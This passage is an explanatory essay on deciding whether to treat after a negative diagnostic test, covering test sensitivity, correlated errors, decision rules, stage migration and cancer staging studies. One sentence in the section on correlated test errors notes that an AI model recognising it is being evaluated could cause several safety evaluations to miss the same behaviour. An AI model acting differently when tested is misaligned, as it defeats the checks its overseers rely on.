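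A third error comes from measuring sensitivity in people whose disease is easier to detect than the patient's. If a scan finds 80% of large deposits and 40% of small ones, a study of men with only large deposits will report a sensitivity of 80%, but the sensitivity for a man whose cancer could only be in small deposits is 40%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) raises the same possibility for patients with severe and mild symptoms. Even within the one study of British patients, Galleri's sensitivity ranged from 49.1% for suspected gynaecological cancer to 80.4% for suspected cancer of the upper digestive tract.

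### Correcting the prior

The prior probability can also be wrong if it comes from counting positive results on an imperfect test. The share of people who test positive includes false positives and leaves out missed cases. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both:

true prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen estimator comes from writing the share of people who test positive as the sum of true and false positives, then solving for the prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied it to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected prevalence is (0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1), or 2.4%, so more than half of the positives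 were probably false. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

When sensitivity is unknown, this correction makes the prior uncertain too. So far, the prostate patient's prior has been fixed at 30%. If his doctors had instead inferred it from the 21.5% of men with positive scans, it would be 66% for a scan with 30% sensitivity and 19% for one with 90% sensitivity. His remaining risk would then range from 59% down to 2.5%, compared with 24% to 4.3% with a fixed prior. The range is wider because a less sensitive scan misses more cancers and, for the same share of positive scans, implies that more men have cancer. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) uses the same relationship to bound the negative predictive value of COVID-19 tests whose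 sensitivity is known only within a range.

The share of positive results can rule out some values of sensitivity. If a scan has a specificity of 95% and is positive in 21.5% of men, its sensitivity must be at least 21.5%, because a lower value would imply a prevalence above 100%.

### When two tests miss the same cases

Doctors who doubt a negative result may order a second test. If the second scan's errors are independent of the first's, another negative result lowers the prostate patient's risk from 15.3% to about 7%, which is below his 10% threshold and changes the decision. The decision stays the same if the second scan repeats all of the first's errors, because his risk is still 15.3%.

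The decision depends on how well the second scan detects cancer in the 120 men whose cancer the first one missed. An independent scan would find 60% of them, or 72, and miss 48. A scan that found none would leave all 120 undetected. The second scan has to find about 49 of them, or two in five, to bring the remaining risk down to 10%. A correlation of about 0.32 between the two scans' results, among men with spread and among men without it, is enough to reverse the decision. This is a modest correlation for two scans that use the same tracer and the same type of camera.

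*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a stool test for hidden blood, which 1,309 patients with symptoms of bowel cancer took twice. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers and the second missed the same one, so the pair found 90%. If the two tests had missed cancers independently, the pair would be expected to find 99%.

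A single missed cancer is weak evidence about whether errors repeat, since a second test with independent errors would still have missed it one time in ten. The 1,299 patients without cancer provide stronger evidence. The first test was wrongly positive in 129 of them and the second in 111. If those errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Something lasting about these patients, such as another source of bleeding, probably caused many of the repeats.

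A second test is more useful if it works differently from the first. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* notes that tests based on the same biology are likely to share false negatives. Repeating the tests does not solve this. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that repeated results converge on the truth only if they are independent given the patient's true condition. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, could similarly cause several safety evaluations to miss the same behaviour.

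### Three decision rules

After the doctors have looked into these errors, they may still have only a range for the scan's sensitivity. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers should report the whole range, and that decision makers can choose sensibly without first picking the most plausible value and treating it as correct. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions.

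For a man with a negative scan, the expected gain from treatment is 10 times his remaining risk, minus 1. Regret is how much less expected gain a choice gives than the best choice for the scan's true sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Remaining risk | Gain from treating | Regret if treated | Regret if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.0% | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 60% | 15.3% | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
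| 90% | 4.3% | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |

The **expected loss** rule gives each possible sensitivity a probability and picks the option with the lowest average loss. If 30% and 90% are equally likely, the mean is 60%, so the doctors should treat, as they would if they knew the sensitivity was 60%. Only the mean matters because it alone determines the expected number of missed cases. That number is 120 whether the scan misses 210 men or 30 with equal probability, or 120 for certain. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes the corresponding point that expected welfare is linear in the probability of illness.

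The doctors must average the sensitivities rather than the remaining risks. Averaging the remaining risks of 24% and 4.3% gives 14.2%, which is too low because a negative result is evidence that the scan has low sensitivity. Averaging the sensitivities also fails if the scan's sensitivity is related to whether the man has cancer. Suppose he is equally likely to be at risk of an aggressive type, with a 50% prior and a sensitivity of 30%, or a mild type, with a 10% prior and a sensitivity of 90%. The mean prior is still 30% and the mean sensitivity still 60%, but his remaining risk is 21%.

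The mean sensitivity is enough for the immediate decision, but a hospital that will scan thousands of men also gains from learning its scan's true sensitivity. If sensitivities of 30% and 90% are equally likely, treating every man with a negative scan gains an average of 415 units per 1,000 men. If the hospital learned the sensitivity first, it would treat these men only if the sensitivity was 30%, and the average gain would rise to about 612.

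The **worst-case rule**, or maximin, compares the worst expected result of each option and needs no probabilities for the sensitivities. Suppose treatment causes a man 1 unit of harm whether or not he has cancer in his nodes, and untreated cancer causes him 10, which matches the values of B and R. The expected harm from treating is 1 at any sensitivity. The expected harm from withholding treatment is 0.43 if the scan is good and 2.40 if it is poor, so the rule favours treatment.

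In effect, the worst-case rule assumes the lowest sensitivity in the range, however unlikely that is. Using free information can also lead to a worse decision by the rule's own standard. Obradović and Ziegler study dilation, in which a definite prior probability becomes a range that includes the prior, whichever result a test gives. They cite an example in which a patient has a 50% chance of a fatal disease, and after a blood test the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the result. A doctor who judges by the worst case never does better by using such a result than by ignoring it, and does worse after at least one of the two results.

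**Minimax regret** chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 0.57 for treating and 1.40 for withholding, so the doctors should again treat. Dominitz and Manski give a shortcut, which is to treat if the midpoint of the range of risk is above the threshold. Here the midpoint is 14.2% and the threshold is 10%. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) contrasts minimax regret with the "ultra-pessimism" of the worst-case rule, since minimax regret judges a result against what was achievable in the circumstances.

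All three rules lead to the same decision for the patient, but they would not if the scan were likely to be better. The table below compares his range with one of 70% to 99%, using the midpoint of each range as the mean.

| Rule | Sensitivity 30% to 90% | Sensitivity 70% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Remaining risk 15.3%: treat | Remaining risk 6.5%: withhold |
| Worst case | Loss of 1 if treated, 2.40 if not: treat | Loss of 1 if treated, 1.19 if not: treat |
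| Minimax regret | Regret of 0.57 if treated, 1.40 if not: treat | Regret of 0.96 if treated, 0.19 if not: withhold |

In the second range, following the worst-case rule means treating everyone, which avoids a possible loss of 0.19 units but risks a loss of 0.96. Few patients would accept this. Minimax regret avoids this result but depends entirely on the ends of the range, so a doctor could change the answer by extending the range to include one more remote possibility. Expected loss is less sensitive to remote possibilities but requires probabilities that the doctors may have no good basis for. If they can defend even a rough mean, expected loss seems the best of the three rules.

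When many similar patients need a decision, a policy can also treat some and not others. If doctors treated a random 71% of the men in the first range, the largest regret would be 0.40 per man, lower than for treating all or none. Cassidy and Manski (2019) apply this kind of diversification to tuberculosis in *Tuberculosis diagnosis and treatment under uncertainty*. Dividing patients would also let doctors compare how the treated and untreated groups fare, but some patients and doctors will consider it unfair to treat similar patients differently.

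### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a well-known rule for regulating hazards whose probability is uncertain. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, summarises it as advice to avoid steps that create a risk of harm and to be cautious until safety is established. In its strong forms, the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and calls for regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. For a test that may miss cases, the principle would mean assuming that the hazard is present until a better test shows otherwise.

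Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and the principle's best-known critic, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version is "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In the prostate patient's case, for example, leaving the nodes untreated risks letting a cancer grow, and irradiating them risks injuring a healthy man, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. People who think the rule clearly favours treatment are usually considering only one of the two risks.

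Sunstein accepts in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend resources on preventing a small chance of complete disaster. His objection shows only that uncertainty alone cannot justify a precaution, because the precaution has uncertain effects too. Someone still has to compare the harm from the precaution with the harm it is meant to prevent, which the loss ratio does.

Defenders of the precautionary principle can retreat to a weaker version, which says only that lacking complete certainty is no reason to do nothing. Critics reply that this is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The principle then seems either empty or self-defeating. The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to escape this dilemma in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that a usable version must specify how serious the harm is, how much evidence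 there must be for it, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate, which means that the version used to recommend it must not also prohibit it, and that less costly precautions are preferable among those that meet this condition.

One version of the rule for the prostate patient might be that doctors should treat him if a scan could plausibly have missed a cancer that may kill him. This rule permits radiation if the side effects are unpleasant but not fatal, because it concerns only deaths. If radiation could also plausibly kill him, the rule would weigh against using it, and the doctors would have to demand stronger evidence of danger from a missed cancer or find a safer precaution. If closer follow-up protected him equally well with less burden, they should choose that.

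Steel's reply shows that a precautionary rule can give consistent advice, so Sunstein's objection does not defeat every version, but the reply does not show that the advice is good. The rule above gives the same advice, to use radiation, whether the remaining risk is 4.3% or 24%, although at 4.3% the expected harm of treatment is more than twice its expected benefit. To avoid such results, someone must consider the size of both harms when choosing the required level of evidence, which is much the same judgement as setting a treatment threshold.

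A precautionary rule is therefore most useful when nobody can defend a rough estimate of the probability. After a negative test result, a rough estimate is usually possible. Even if the doctors knew only that the scan was better than chance, the patient's remaining risk could not exceed his prior of 30%. His largest regret would be 1 unit if treated and 2 if untreated, so minimax regret would favour treatment without a separate precautionary rule.

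## How often cancer staging misses disease

Before treating a cancer, doctors estimate how far it has spread. Most use the TNM system, in which T describes the size or depth of the tumour, N whether cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, and M whether it has reached distant organs. These give a stage from I to IV. The clinical stage is based on scans, endoscopy and biopsies done before surgery, and it largely determines which treatment a patient gets first. A pathologist determines the pathological stage after surgery by examining the removed tissue under a microscope. Understaging means the clinical stage was lower than the pathological stage.

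To measure how often clinical staging misses disease, researchers compare the clinical and pathological stages of patients who have both and count the disagreements, using the pathological stage as the reference standard.

### Stomach and colon cancer in the United States

The National Cancer Database collects hospital records on more than 70% of Americans diagnosed with cancer. *High Prevalence of Clinical Understaging in Early Gastric Cancer* (Adams, De La Torre Cisneros et al., 2026) used it to study 4,370 patients with clinical stage I stomach cancer who had surgery without chemotherapy beforehand. Their tumours seemed to reach no deeper than the muscle of the stomach wall, with no cancer in the lymph nodes. Pathologists found a deeper tumour, cancer in the nodes or distant spread in 1,572 of them (36%). Doctors generally offer chemotherapy before surgery to patients with disease this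 advanced, so these patients had missed the chance to receive it.

The 36% is the risk that remains after a negative result, because everyone in the study had already had one. The data do not give the sensitivity of clinical staging, because they exclude patients whose advanced disease doctors had recognised before surgery.

The risk of understaging rose with tumour size and with grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look. For a 2.5 cm tumour, the estimated probability of understaging was 17% if the cells resembled normal ones, 32% if they were moderately abnormal and 52% if they were very abnormal. Across all grades, the probability rose from 24% at 1.5 cm to 50% at 3.3 cm. Two patients with the same clinical stage can therefore have risks on opposite sides of a treatment threshold.

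Doctors cannot yet apply these figures directly, because the sizes and grades came from pathologists' reports after surgery. Adams and In (2026) argue in a commentary on the study, published in *ASO Author Reflections*, that endoscopists should routinely measure tumours before surgery. They also note that the rate of understaging has hardly changed in nearly a decade. An earlier study of the same database found inaccurate staging in 40% of patients diagnosed between 2009 and 2016.

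Understaging is about as common in early colon cancer. *Accuracy of Clinical Staging of Localized Colon Cancer* (Emile, Horesh and colleagues, 2024) analysed 125,473 patients from the database who had surgery without earlier treatment. Among those with both stages on record, the clinical stage was too low in 25.9% and too high in 2.6%. Of the patients in clinical stage I, 39.6% had more advanced disease.

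For lymph nodes alone, clinical staging had a sensitivity of 50.7% and a specificity of 96.9%. Of 94,945 patients whose nodes seemed clear, 20,525 (21.6%) had cancer in them. The sensitivity figure means that staging missed about one in two patients with nodal disease. Emile and colleagues mistakenly write in their discussion that it missed one in five, which is roughly the share of all patients whose nodal stage was too low.

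### The lung cancer table

In *The Accuracy of Clinical Staging of Stage I-IIIa Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Navani, Fisher and colleagues (2018) used individual records for 698 patients from nine randomised trials of chemotherapy before surgery. They included only the control groups, who had surgery without chemotherapy, so that no drug could have shrunk the cancer between clinical staging and surgery. The clinical stage was too low in 34% of patients and too high in 14%.

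The lymph node table allows every measure of accuracy to be calculated. N0 means no cancer in the nodes, N1 cancer in nodes in or next to the lung, N2 cancer in nodes in the centre of the chest on the tumour's side, and N3 cancer in more distant nodes, such as those on the other side of the chest.

| Clinical stage | Pathological N0 | Pathological N1 | Pathological N2 | Pathological N3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
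| N0 | 259 | 74 | 57 | 1 | 391 |
| N1 | 56 | 67 | 29 | 0 | 152 |
| N2 | 28 | 19 | 104 | 4 | 155 |
| All | 343 | 160 | 190 | 5 | 698 |

The first row contains the 391 patients with a negative result. Of these, 74 + 57 + 1 = 132 had nodal disease, so the risk of nodal disease after a negative result was 132/391, or 34%. The bottom row shows that 160 + 190 + 5 = 355 patients had nodal disease in all. Clinical staging found some nodal disease in 355 − 132 = 223 of them, a sensitivity of 63%, and missed it in the other 37%. Of the 343 patients without nodal disease, 259 had a negative result, a specificity of 76%.

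The 37% measures how often the test misses nodal disease, while the 34% is the figure a doctor would compare with the treatment threshold for a patient whose nodes look clear. The two are close only because the number of patients with nodal disease (355) happened to be close to the number with a negative result (391).

Both figures depend on the choice of hazard. Patients with N0 or N1 disease are generally candidates for surgery. Doctors may offer chemotherapy and radiation instead for N2 disease, and usually do for N3. If the hazard is N2 or N3 disease, clinical staging found 108 of the 195 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 55%. The other 87 were among the 543 patients staged as N0 or N1, so the remaining risk in that group was 16%. Staging missed a larger share of these cases, yet a negative result left only half as much risk, because the hazard was less common.

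Navani and colleagues report that, among 698 patients, clinical staging missed nodal disease in 19% and misclassified nodal status in 38%. Both figures are shares of all patients, so neither shows how often staging misses nodal disease when it is present, or how likely nodal disease is after staging finds none.

The trials recruited patients between 1987 and 2005, and only 67 of the 698 had a PET-CT scan, which is now common. Better scans may have improved accuracy only slightly. In a Dutch audit of 2,336 patients treated in 2013 and 2014, when PET-CT was routine, only 54% had an accurate clinical stage, compared with 52% in the trials.

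### CT and ultrasound in a Korean trial

The South Korean trial KLASS-02 compared keyhole and open surgery for locally advanced stomach cancer. *Accuracy of preoperative clinical staging for locally advanced gastric cancer* (Kim, Hyung and colleagues, 2022) compared clinical and pathological stages in 1,024 of the trial's patients.

CT measured tumour depth poorly. Of 386 tumours staged as T2 on CT, only 28% were T2, while 41% were shallower and 30% deeper. Endoscopic ultrasound, which uses a probe inside the stomach, did no better. Of 215 tumours it staged as T2, 24% were T2.

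CT was hardly more useful for lymph nodes. Of the 432 patients whose nodes looked clear on CT, 195 (45%) had nodal disease. Among all 1,011 patients with a known nodal stage, 563 (56%) had nodal disease, so a negative scan lowered its probability only from 56% to 45%. Sensitivity was 65% and specificity only 53%. Radiologists counted a node as cancerous if it was more than 8 mm across, but smaller nodes can contain cancer and inflammation can enlarge healthy ones.

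Many of the trial's errors were overstaging, and 26% of the patients turned out to have early cancer. One reason is that when tests disagreed about the depth of a tumour, the investigators used the more advanced finding, which raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The usual convention does the opposite, since the Union for International Cancer Control, according to Navani and colleagues, advises doctors who are unsure between two categories to choose the lower one. A doctor who follows that rule and then treats strictly by stage chooses less treatment whenever there is doubt, whatever the loss ratio.

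### PSMA PET for prostate cancer

PSMA PET has the opposite weakness to CT in the Korean trial. It rarely flags healthy nodes but misses many cancerous ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of 68Ga-PSMA-11 PET for Pelvic Nodal Metastasis Detection* (Hope, Eiber and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest early trial. Of 277 men who had surgery after the scan, 75 had cancer in their pelvic nodes. Three readers who did not know the pathology results found it in 30 of them, a sensitivity of 40% (95% confidence interval 30% to 51%). The scan was negative in 192 of the 202 men without nodal disease, a specificity of 95%. Of the 237 men with a negative scan, 45 (19%) had cancer in their pelvic nodes.

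In the trial by Giesel and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 40% to 56% when the researchers left out deposits smaller than 3 mm, and to 69% when they left out those smaller than 5 mm.

Cerci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) found much better results in a more recent study, *68Ga-PSMA-11 in Staging of Unfavorable Intermediate- and High-Risk Prostate Cancer*. They scanned 775 men in 11 countries, 593 of whom had surgery, and report a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 93.5%. They suggest that earlier studies varied in their patients and methods, but say the gap between their miss rate and an earlier pooled rate is difficult to explain. Their published rates fit a calculation based on 539 of the 593 men who had surgery. They also do not describe using central readers who were unaware of other findings, which the two less favourable trials did.

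The disagreement affects whether to treat the prostate patient with a 30% prior, whose treatment threshold is 10%. After a negative scan, his remaining risk would be 21% using Hope and colleagues' figures and 5% using Cerci and colleagues'. Most of the evidence supports the higher figure. Esperto and colleagues put typical pooled estimates of sensitivity at roughly 50% to 80%, and at 50% his risk would still be 18%.

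Hope and colleagues advise surgeons not to treat a negative scan as a reason to leave the pelvic nodes in place. *The Role of PSMA PET Imaging in Prostate Cancer* cites research suggesting that most men with negative scans, especially those at intermediate risk, could safely keep their nodes. Both positions may be right, but for men who had different risks of cancer in the nodes before the scan.

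Across the studies that report results for lymph nodes, the share of cases a test missed is a poor guide to the remaining risk.

| Patients | Had nodal disease | True cases missed | Specificity | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, US database | 35% | 49% | 97% | 22% |
| Lung, nine trials | 51% | 37% | 76% | 34% |
| Stomach, KLASS-02 | 56% | 35% | 53% | 45% |
| Prostate, first PSMA PET trial | 27% | 60% | 95% | 19% |

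Patients with a negative PSMA PET scan had the lowest remaining risk of nodal disease, even though PSMA PET missed the largest share of cases. CT in the Korean trial missed the smallest share, but the risk after a negative scan was the highest. Nodal disease was half as common in the prostate trial, and the scan's high specificity meant that most men without nodal disease tested negative.

### Who has surgery, and what pathologists miss

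Staging studies include only patients who had surgery, and the scan can influence who has surgery. In Hope and colleagues' trial, doctors saw the scan results and often chose radiation or drugs for men with visible nodal disease, which excluded many of the easiest cases to detect. The scan showed cancer in the pelvic nodes of 52% of the 487 men who did not have surgery, compared with 14% of those who did.

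A rough calculation suggests how much this lowered the measured sensitivity. If scan results were as reliable in the men who did not have surgery as in those who did, 75% of positives would be true and 19% of negatives false. Among the men without surgery, 189 of the 252 with positive scans and about 45 of the 235 with negative scans would then have had nodal disease. Adding them to the men who had surgery gives 219 cases found out of about 309, a sensitivity of 71% instead of 40%.

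This bias works in the opposite direction to the one in studies that mainly check positive results. It affects the remaining risk much less, because that risk is calculated only from men with negative scans. For a decision about such a man, the 19% observed after surgery is a better guide than a risk calculated from the trial's sensitivity, provided that he resembles the men with negative scans who had surgery. Selection cannot fully explain the low sensitivity. In Giesel and colleagues' trial, doctors cancelled surgery because of the scan for only 13% of men, and sensitivity was still 40%.

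Radiation or chemotherapy given before surgery can destroy cancer in the nodes before a pathologist examines them, so a scan that missed the cancer may seem accurate. The American studies avoided this problem by excluding patients treated this way, but doctors tend to give these treatments to patients they consider at higher risk, so the results may not apply to those patients.

Pathologists also miss disease. They examine thin slices of each node, and a small deposit may lie between the slices. In *Occult axillary lymph node metastases are of no prognostic significance*, researchers re-examined nodes from 477 breast cancer patients whose first result had been clear. Using extra slices and a stain that highlights cancer cells, they found cancer in 60 patients (13%), including ten in whom it had been visible on the original slides. *Occult axillary node metastases in breast cancer* cites a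 study of 921 patients in which cutting 36 sections from each block of tissue revealed metastases in 9%. In stomach cancer, *Detection of sentinel and non-sentinel lymph node micrometastases by complete serial sectioning* reports tiny deposits in 4 of 35 patients whose nodes had seemed clear.

Counting these deposits would make scans look less sensitive, but finding them may not help patients. The breast cancer study concluded that the deposits made no difference to prognosis, and none of the 35 stomach cancer patients had a recurrence during follow-up. The benefit of treatment, B, may be much smaller in such cases than in an average case.

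A pathologist also cannot find cancer in a node that never reaches the laboratory. This probably explains half of Hope and colleagues' ten false positives, because scans after surgery showed the suspicious nodes still in place. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of lung cancer surgery in which pathologists received no nodes from the centre of the chest in 27% of operations. When surgeons started using a kit for collecting and labelling nodes, this fell to 1%. Without the kit, some patients with N2 disease would have counted as correctly staged.

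### Stage migration

When tests improve, survival can appear to rise in every stage although no patient lives longer. The cause is stage migration, the movement of patients into higher stages as doctors find spread that they would previously have missed. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) identified it in lung cancer in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*. Six-month survival was higher among patients first treated in 1977 than among patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964, both overall and in each of the three main stages. The later patients had undergone many new kinds of scan. When the researchers instead classified everyone by symptoms, which the scans could not change, survival in the two groups was similar.

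The Will Rogers phenomenon is named after the American humorist, who said that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* quotes the remark.

Suppose a hospital has 300 cancer patients, 100 in each of three stages, and buys a better scanner. The new scans reveal spread in 20 patients who would have been in stage I, so they move to stage II. Of these 20, 12 will survive for five years. Another 20 patients move from stage II to stage III, and 6 of them will survive that long. Everyone gets the same treatment as before.

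| Stage | Five-year survivors, old scanner | Five-year survivors, new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| I | 80 of 100 (80%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| II | 50 of 100 (50%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| III | 10 of 100 (10%) | 16 of 120 (13%) |
| All | 140 of 300 (47%) | 140 of 300 (47%) |

The same 140 people survive, but the survival rate rises in every stage because patients moved to a later stage have a worse outlook than those who remain in the earlier stage and a better outlook than those already in the later stage.

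Suppose the hospital began giving stage II patients a new drug in the same year. In a comparison with earlier patients, the drug would appear to raise survival by six percentage points even if it did nothing. If it reduced survival by six points, it would appear harmless. A randomised trial avoids this error because doctors stage both groups in the same way.

Comparing treatments within the same period can also mislead if the patients were staged differently. Patients who have surgery for early lung cancer receive a pathological stage, while those who have focused radiation receive only a clinical one. In Navani and colleagues' data, 44% of patients in clinical stage I had more advanced disease. If researchers compared surgical patients in pathological stage I with radiation patients in clinical stage I, surgery would look better even if the treatments were equally effective.

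Similar confusion arises over how many nodes surgeons should remove. Androutsopoulou and colleagues cite an American study of 16,800 lung cancer patients with clear nodes, in which survival rose with the number of nodes pathologists examined, up to about 11 to 16. The study attributed this to more accurate staging, since a patient with many clear nodes is less likely to have undetected spread. The pattern therefore doesn't show that removing more nodes cures more people.

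Changing the staging rules can move patients to a different stage, just as a new scanner can. When a British group applied a new edition of the staging system to patients with oesophageal cancer, 11.9% of them changed stage. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* reports that this altered the survival figures for stages I and II, although the patients were the same.

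Overall survival is a useful but imperfect check. Stage migration leaves it unchanged, as *Using relative survival measures for cross-sectional and longitudinal benchmarks* notes. But in *The Will Rogers phenomenon*, overall survival was higher in the later group partly because newer tests had found cancers sooner, so survival was measured from an earlier date.

### How much harm a miss does

Understaged patients usually do worse than others with the same clinical stage. In Adams and colleagues' study, five-year survival was 50% among the understaged patients and 77% among the rest. The understaged patients had more advanced cancer and would probably have done worse even if doctors had known how advanced it was, so the gap does not measure the harm of missing the disease. In Navani and colleagues' lung cancer data, understaged patients also died sooner, but the difference disappeared when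 the researchers compared patients with the same pathological stage.

The harm of a miss is how much worse a patient does than if doctors had known about the disease. For stomach cancer, Adams and colleagues cite a randomised trial, PRODIGY, that gives some idea of its size. Among patients already known to have locally advanced cancer, eight-year survival was 63% with chemotherapy before and after surgery, and 55% with chemotherapy only afterwards. If understaged patients would benefit as much, giving chemotherapy first to 1,000 patients in clinical stage I would save about 29 of the 360 with more advanced disease and treat the other 640 needlessly. The benefit could be smaller, because disease that scans miss tends to be less extensive, or larger, because only 62% of the understaged patients in the American study received chemotherapy after surgery.

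In a Dutch study, *Effect of understaging on local recurrence of rectal cancer*, Giesen, Borstlap and colleagues (2020) followed 1,548 patients who had surgery in 2011. The clinical nodal stage was too low in 233 of them (15%). Of the 695 patients whose nodes had seemed clear, 168 (24%) had cancer in them. The researchers found no significant effect of understaging on survival or on local recurrence, the return of the cancer in the pelvis. Local recurrence occurred in 5% of all patients within three years.

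The absence of a statistically significant effect is weak evidence that misses are harmless. Among patients with up to three cancerous nodes, the estimated rate of local recurrence was 1.67 times as high if doctors had understaged them (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 4.12). Among those with four or more, it was 1.91 times as high (0.75 to 4.84). Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined ratio of about 1.8 (0.9 to 3.4), so the data are compatible with both no harm and a tripling of the recurrence rate.

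Comparing patients with the same pathological stage is also biased, because nodes that look normal on a scan probably contain less cancer than nodes that look diseased. Among patients with four or more cancerous nodes, three-year survival was 70% in those whom doctors had understaged and 48% in those whose nodal stage was correct. Understaging is unlikely to have helped patients, and their less extensive disease could hide some of the harm it caused.

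Dutch doctors seldom withheld treatment because of a negative scan. National guidelines at the time recommended radiation before surgery for nearly all but the earliest tumours, whether or not the nodes looked clear, and only 131 of the 1,548 patients had no treatment before surgery. Radiation may also have cleared cancer from some nodes before pathologists examined them, so the true number of misses could be higher than 233. The study suggests that missing nodal disease does little harm when patients receive radiation anyway, but it does not show that doctors could safely omit radiation after a negative scan. Only 25 patients with missed nodal disease had no treatment before surgery. At the 8% local recurrence rate among all patients who went straight to surgery, about two of these 25 would have had a recurrence, too few to reveal even a large effect.

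## Cancer trials that treated or withheld treatment after a negative test

A randomised trial can directly measure whether treatment is worthwhile after a negative test. Researchers take patients who tested negative and treat one group immediately and the other only if disease appears. The average difference between the groups is p × B − (1 − p) × R, the expected gain from treatment, so researchers don't need to know the test's sensitivity. But the result applies only to patients with a similar risk and includes only the benefits and harms that the researchers measured.

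Such trials have led to opposite conclusions in different cancers. Patients with mouth cancer lived longer if surgeons removed lymph nodes that had seemed clear. Women with breast cancer did just as well if surgeons left nodes in place, even though more than a quarter of these women probably still had cancer there. In colon cancer, whether treatment helps after a negative test seems to depend on how advanced the tumour was.

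### Mouth cancer and the 20% threshold

Mouth cancer usually spreads first to lymph nodes in the neck. Surgeons can often remove a small tumour through the mouth without opening the neck. If the nodes seem clear, surgeons can either remove them anyway (elective neck dissection) or monitor the neck and operate only if cancer appears there.

Scans miss about half of the hidden spread of oral cancer to the neck. *Elective neck dissection in oral squamous cell carcinoma*, a 2019 review by de Bree, Takes and colleagues, cites pooled sensitivities of 47% for CT, 57% for MRI, 48% for PET and 63% for ultrasound in patients whose necks felt normal. None of these scans can detect the smallest deposits.

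Many surgeons still decide whether to treat the neck using a threshold from a 1994 decision analysis. The analysis compared neck dissection, radiation and observation, using probabilities from earlier studies, and recommended treatment if the chance of hidden spread was above 20%. That threshold implies a loss ratio of 4.

De Bree and colleagues question two assumptions behind the analysis. The first was that treatment would succeed in only half of patients whose untreated necks later developed cancer. The second was three doctors' ratings of the possible outcomes, which were 1.0 for a neck that stayed clear under observation, 0.97 for a neck dissection, and 0.94 for recovery after late treatment.

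A simplified version shows how these numbers produce a threshold. Suppose that immediate treatment saves 60% of patients with hidden spread (an invented figure), that death counts as zero, and that everyone without hidden spread survives. Then:

B = 0.60 × 0.97 − 0.50 × 0.94 = 0.112

R = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03

The threshold is 0.03 / 0.142, or 21%. It changes a great deal if either assumption changes slightly.

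| Assumption | B | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.112 | 0.030 | 21% |
| Late treatment saves 55% | 0.065 | 0.030 | 32% |
| Late treatment saves 60% | 0.018 | 0.030 | 63% |
| Neck dissection is half as burdensome | 0.121 | 0.015 | 11% |

The threshold is so unstable because B is a small difference between two much larger numbers, the success of treating now and the success of treating later. This helps to explain why other analyses reached different thresholds. A 2009 analysis used the same decision tree with newer figures for recurrence, late treatment and survival, and arrived at 44.4%. A 2008 analysis favoured observation if the rate of hidden spread was below 17% or if late treatment succeeded more than 73% of the time. *Management of neck metastases in head and neck cancer*, a British guideline, notes that the 20% figure dates from a time when surgeons mostly used a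 more extensive operation, and that today's milder treatments have led some doctors to support treating at a risk of 5% to 15%.

Patients may also rate the outcomes differently from doctors. In one survey that de Bree and colleagues cite, patients under observation whose necks stayed clear averaged a health score of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for those whose cancer returned in the neck and 0.77 for those who had neck treatment. With those scores, the simplified model's threshold rises to 51%. In another survey, patients who had a limited neck dissection scored higher (0.834) than patients under observation (0.804), which would make R negative and justify surgery for everyone. The groups probably differed in other ways, so neither survey gives a reliable value for R.

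### The Mumbai trial

Surgeons at the Tata Memorial Centre in Mumbai compared the two policies in a randomised trial published in 2015. Their patients had small tumours on one side of the mouth and no detectable cancer in the neck, although 8% had an uncertain or suspicious ultrasound. One group had an immediate neck dissection. The surgeons monitored the other group and operated on the neck only if cancer appeared there.

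In an analysis of 496 patients, 80.0% of the immediate-surgery group were alive after three years (95% confidence interval 74.1% to 85.8%), compared with 67.5% of the observation group (61.0% to 73.9%). The hazard ratio for death, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 0.64 (0.45 to 0.92). Immediate surgery therefore prevented about one death over three years for every eight patients treated. The trial's safety committee recommended stopping recruitment early.

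Pathologists found cancer in the neck nodes of 72 of the 243 patients who had immediate surgery (30%). Cancer appeared in the necks of 114 of the 253 patients under observation (45%). The two groups should have started with the same amount of hidden spread, so pathologists probably missed some small deposits. The remaining risk after a negative examination was therefore about 30% to 45%.

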